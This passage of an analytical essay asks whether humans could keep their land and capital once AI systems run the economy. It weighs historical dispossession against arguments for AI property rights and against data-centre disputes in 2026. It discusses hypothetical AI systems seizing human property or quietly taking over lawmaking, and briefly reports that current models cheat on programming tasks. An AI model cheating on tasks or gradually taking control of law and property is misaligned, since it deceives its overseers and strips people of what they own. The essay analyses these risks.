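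A tenant who is outbid for his home loses it without being dispossessed, because nobody has taken any property from him. The first people at risk would therefore be those who own little. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes a similar point about people with few savings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.) Landowners would be in danger mainly if the rules changed, for example if a government taxed land at its new value. Some Native American families lost their allotments over unpaid property tax, although they had full title.

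Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states, which are better evidence about political influence than about property. They do not test whether such governments seize more land. They also mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, but as an example of cultures that can flourish with little influence over the states around them.

### What happened to the aristocracy

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is about whether people could live comfortably off their investments in an AI economy and keep control of it. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in countries that had no revolution.

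The essay gives several reasons. The best returns moved from land to factories and railways, and landowners had no simple way to invest in every new business. Industrialists also knew better than landlords how much a site was worth to their businesses, so they kept much of the gain. Managers had more control over a company than its distant shareholders did. AI systems that ran businesses could build up their own capital in the same way, and even a small leak of value to them would compound.

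Suppose people own everything at first, the economy doubles every decade, and they lose a tenth of their remaining share each decade. After a century they would own about 35 percent of an economy 1,024 times as large, which would make them about 357 times as rich. The essay accepts that living standards could rise like this. But the supply of land would be the same, and people would be bidding for it against the owners of the other 65 percent.

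Readers of the essay disagreed about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that we notice the royal families who survived and forget the ones who lost everything, a selection problem that also affects famous cases of land loss. A third argued that loyal AI systems would change the outcome, since the aristocracy might have kept its position if a matching share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making aristocrats richer.

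The comparison with English landlords is a weak test of the dispossession claim. Landlords were the stronger party in enclosure, and they later lost economic power because factories earned more than land, not because others sought to take their land. Their decline is good evidence that owning most of the capital now does not secure control of the economy later, but much weaker evidence that anyone would take that capital away.

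### Shared law and gains from trade

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposing case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mainly needs neighbours who respect his property, and it matters little what else they want. He argued that if the robots followed the same law with people as with each other, people could live well on their savings.

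*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives a reason why AI systems might respect human property rights. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, starts from the example of Alaska, where people own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution to let them seize it, and would win any war. Assadi argues that they don't because everybody else would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. If AI systems could own property and earn wages, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if human labour had become worthless.

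Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead. They argue that present law traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes the AI systems they have in mind as having goals that partly overlap with ours.

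To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 5 to each side. A side that strikes first gets 8 and leaves the other with 0, and if both strike, each gets 2. Each side then does better by striking, whatever the other does. If AI systems can make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides can make many small trades that together add 4 to the value of peace for each. Peace is then worth 9 to each side, more than the 8 from striking a peaceful partner.

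Striking is still the better reply to an attack, so the peace depends on each side expecting the other to keep it. It also depends on humans having something to sell. If the gains from trade fall below 3, striking first again brings more than keeping the peace. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AI systems will want to buy human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. Their argument is therefore most convincing for a period when AI systems are powerful but still need people. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about what comes after that. Hanson and Assadi try to answer this harder case, in which AI systems no longer need people.

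### Would other owners take fright?

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, objected that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things. If humans produced nothing, he argued, AI systems could take human property and still respect the property of every system that worked. Assadi replied that newer systems will eventually make today's obsolete, so a system that expects this has reason to oppose any rule that lets others take the savings of those who are no longer useful. Even if the strongest systems did not fear this, he added, weaker ones might refuse to work for them at the old wages.

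The history of land gives reason to doubt this. American settlers kept investing while Congress removed Native nations, and the English remained confident in freehold through decades of enclosure. In both cases, secure owners saw a clear difference between their own claims and the claims of people losing land. AI systems might likewise distinguish between humans and themselves, rather than between useful and useless owners. If so, an obsolete system would have no reason to expect the treatment humans had received.

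Assadi argues that most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war, and that denying AI systems any rights is what would make the division between humans and AIs important to the AIs. That is a fair point about rebellion, but a legislature could carry out enclosure and allotment without a war between two camps and without most owners taking part.

His main historical example has a similar weakness. Under "War Communism", from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and farm produce. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell 80 percent and the grain harvest fell 40 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain, so the collapse is poor evidence of what would happen if a government took only from owners who produced nothing.

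### Conquest and its exceptions

Filan also pointed out that societies with better technology have sometimes killed people with worse technology and taken what they had, an argument he attributes to Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

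These examples support Kulveit and colleagues at least as well as they support Assadi. The Mongols spared the farmers because farmers could pay taxes, and Assadi says the Spanish kept Aztec royals because this made Mexico easier to govern. Conquerors may let people keep their property when those people are useful to them, but people in an AI economy might not be useful. Even where princes survived, their subjects may have lost their fields.

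Assadi accepts that Native Americans lost far more, but he thinks the United States gained little from their losses. In his account, President Jefferson wanted the Cherokee and other nations to adopt modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and settlers could have the rest without harming them. President Jackson abandoned this policy, out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers out. Other Native nations learned not to trust American promises, and the wars that followed were costly.

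Even if Assadi is right, the Jeffersonian policy he prefers would have left these nations with about a tenth of their land, only a little more than tribes kept overall. It would have been less violent and might have paid better, but it is not a reassuring model for human landowners.

Removal could also harm the country and still benefit the settlers who demanded it, much as the standing army did in Anderson and McChesney's account. A group of AI systems might face the same temptation, because if it seized a valuable tract, it would keep the whole gain, while every owner in the economy would share the loss of confidence. The other systems would have to police the takers to prevent this, and Assadi thinks they might. He says the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land, but it did not.

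Assadi's clearest example of a seizure that benefited the taker is Tasmania, where the islanders had no authorities the British could negotiate with. He infers that people are in most danger if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly and separately from human society.

### Strong titles and who controls them

People would enter an AI economy with better legal claims than most of the weak holders in this history. Their deeds and shares are recorded in official registers, courts uphold them, and in many countries the owners can vote. Legally, a homeowner today is closer to an English freeholder than to a cottager whose right to graze a cow rested on custom.

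Assadi relies on this head start. He expects AI systems to remain worse than people at some jobs for a long time, so they will work in mixed organisations, under human law, before they overtake everyone. By then, he thinks, their wealth will depend on the same rules. He compares the result to the present economy, in which a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, a far better organised business. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that AI agents with their own goals will probably appear before they greatly surpass humans, and that a legal framework could let them pursue those goals openly.

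The ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon does not run the courts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases, until people can no longer understand the rules they live under. If that happened, a strong title would protect its owner only while those systems recognised it. African landowners in the Cape similarly lost their protection when a parliament they did not control changed the franchise.

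The rules might also change without anyone intending to affect human property. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticises economists for assuming that AI will change some numbers in their models but not the basic structure of the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which ordinary property relations lose all meaning, possibly because benevolent AI systems have levelled inequalities. An owner could lose his land in such a world and still be better off.

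Strong title therefore distinguishes this case from most colonial ones and makes a quick loss less likely, but it protects less against a slow change in who makes the law.

### Would AI systems want to take anything?

All of this assumes that some AI system, or somebody using one, wants what people own. Whether that is true depends largely on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In the LessWrong discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one participant thought future systems might keep following written specifications that tell them to obey the law, and that business leaders and politicians would have every reason to preserve the existing order, so money could keep its value. Others replied that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, and that a company could direct an obedient AI against the rest of the world. In that last case, humans would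 still be the ones taking property, as they have been throughout this history, and better alignment would make them more powerful.

Assadi argues that even an AI system with a strange goal could prefer trade to revolution. A system whose only goal was paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which would be safer. He also thinks property rights would give companies a reason to align their systems, because they would want the systems to hand over their wages willingly. Filan objected that a company able to train such a system could train it to respect people instead. Assadi agreed that property rights would add little if alignment were guaranteed forever, but he expects the values of later generations to drift.

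Small risks may also add up. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize human property. If 200 systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. An attempt might fail, but Filan pointed out that once one party has broken property rights, the others have less reason to respect them.

### Data centres on tribal land

AI already adds to the demand for land, electricity and water, although companies run by people are doing the buying. Stan (2026) reports in *AI's data-centre land rush reaches Native reservations* that developers are interested in tribal land and the electricity and water available there, and that communities are divided between hopes of income and fears of "data colonialism".

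*Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), a survey on Turtle Talk, a blog about Native American law, lists some tribes that reject large data centres, some that welcome them, and some that have imposed moratoria while they study the matter. The Northern Cheyenne council voted to ban them, Ironcloud reports in *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (2026). The Apsáalooke, or Crow, had not taken a position by late October.

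These governments can refuse, which most of their predecessors could not do for long. But refusing is harder when money is short. The Caddo Nation of Oklahoma lost its casino in 2017, and its chairman, Bobby Gonzalez, told a reporter, "We're not poor. We're broke." Know Your Rights Camp's *You Can't Drink Data* (2026), an advocacy group's summary, describes a former council member arguing against giving technology companies control over the nation's future. If the Caddo accepted an offer, it would be a sale rather than dispossession, though perhaps at a lower price than a richer nation could get.

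A tribe also has less say over a data centre built outside its boundary, even if it draws on the same river. In *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers*, Ironcloud (2026) accuses companies in New Mexico of treating consultation with tribes as optional. This is an advocate's account, and it concerns consultation rather than a proven loss of land.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

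On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) takes this count from CNBC and cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in the industry's favour. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) gives the same result.

Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Tax breaks were also an issue. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the projected cost of Texas's sales tax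 exemption for data centres was approaching $3.3 billion, and the state's newly elected senator had called for an end to the exemption.

The results are good evidence that votes can still hold back some of the world's richest companies, even when the companies badly want a site. They fit the fourth part of the dispossession claim, since the people who objected had bargaining power and used it. But most of them were limiting what the owner could build on the land, rather than defending a claim to it themselves, and a farmer who had hoped to sell to a developer may have been worse off because of the vote.

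Many residents stood to lose cheap power, clean air or plentiful water. A household has no title to a low electricity price, and nobody has to compensate it if a new data centre pushes the price up. Villagers who used a common without a right that a court would recognise were similarly unprotected, but unlike these residents, they could not vote.

The measures were also not a random sample, because a question reaches the ballot only where opponents have organised. A company that loses in one town may build in another with fewer objectors, so 40 defeats could move data centres without reducing their number. These companies also depend on permits from human officials and on courts with human judges. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a time when AI systems do that work and governments no longer need voters' taxes or labour. An election held now cannot test what would happen then.
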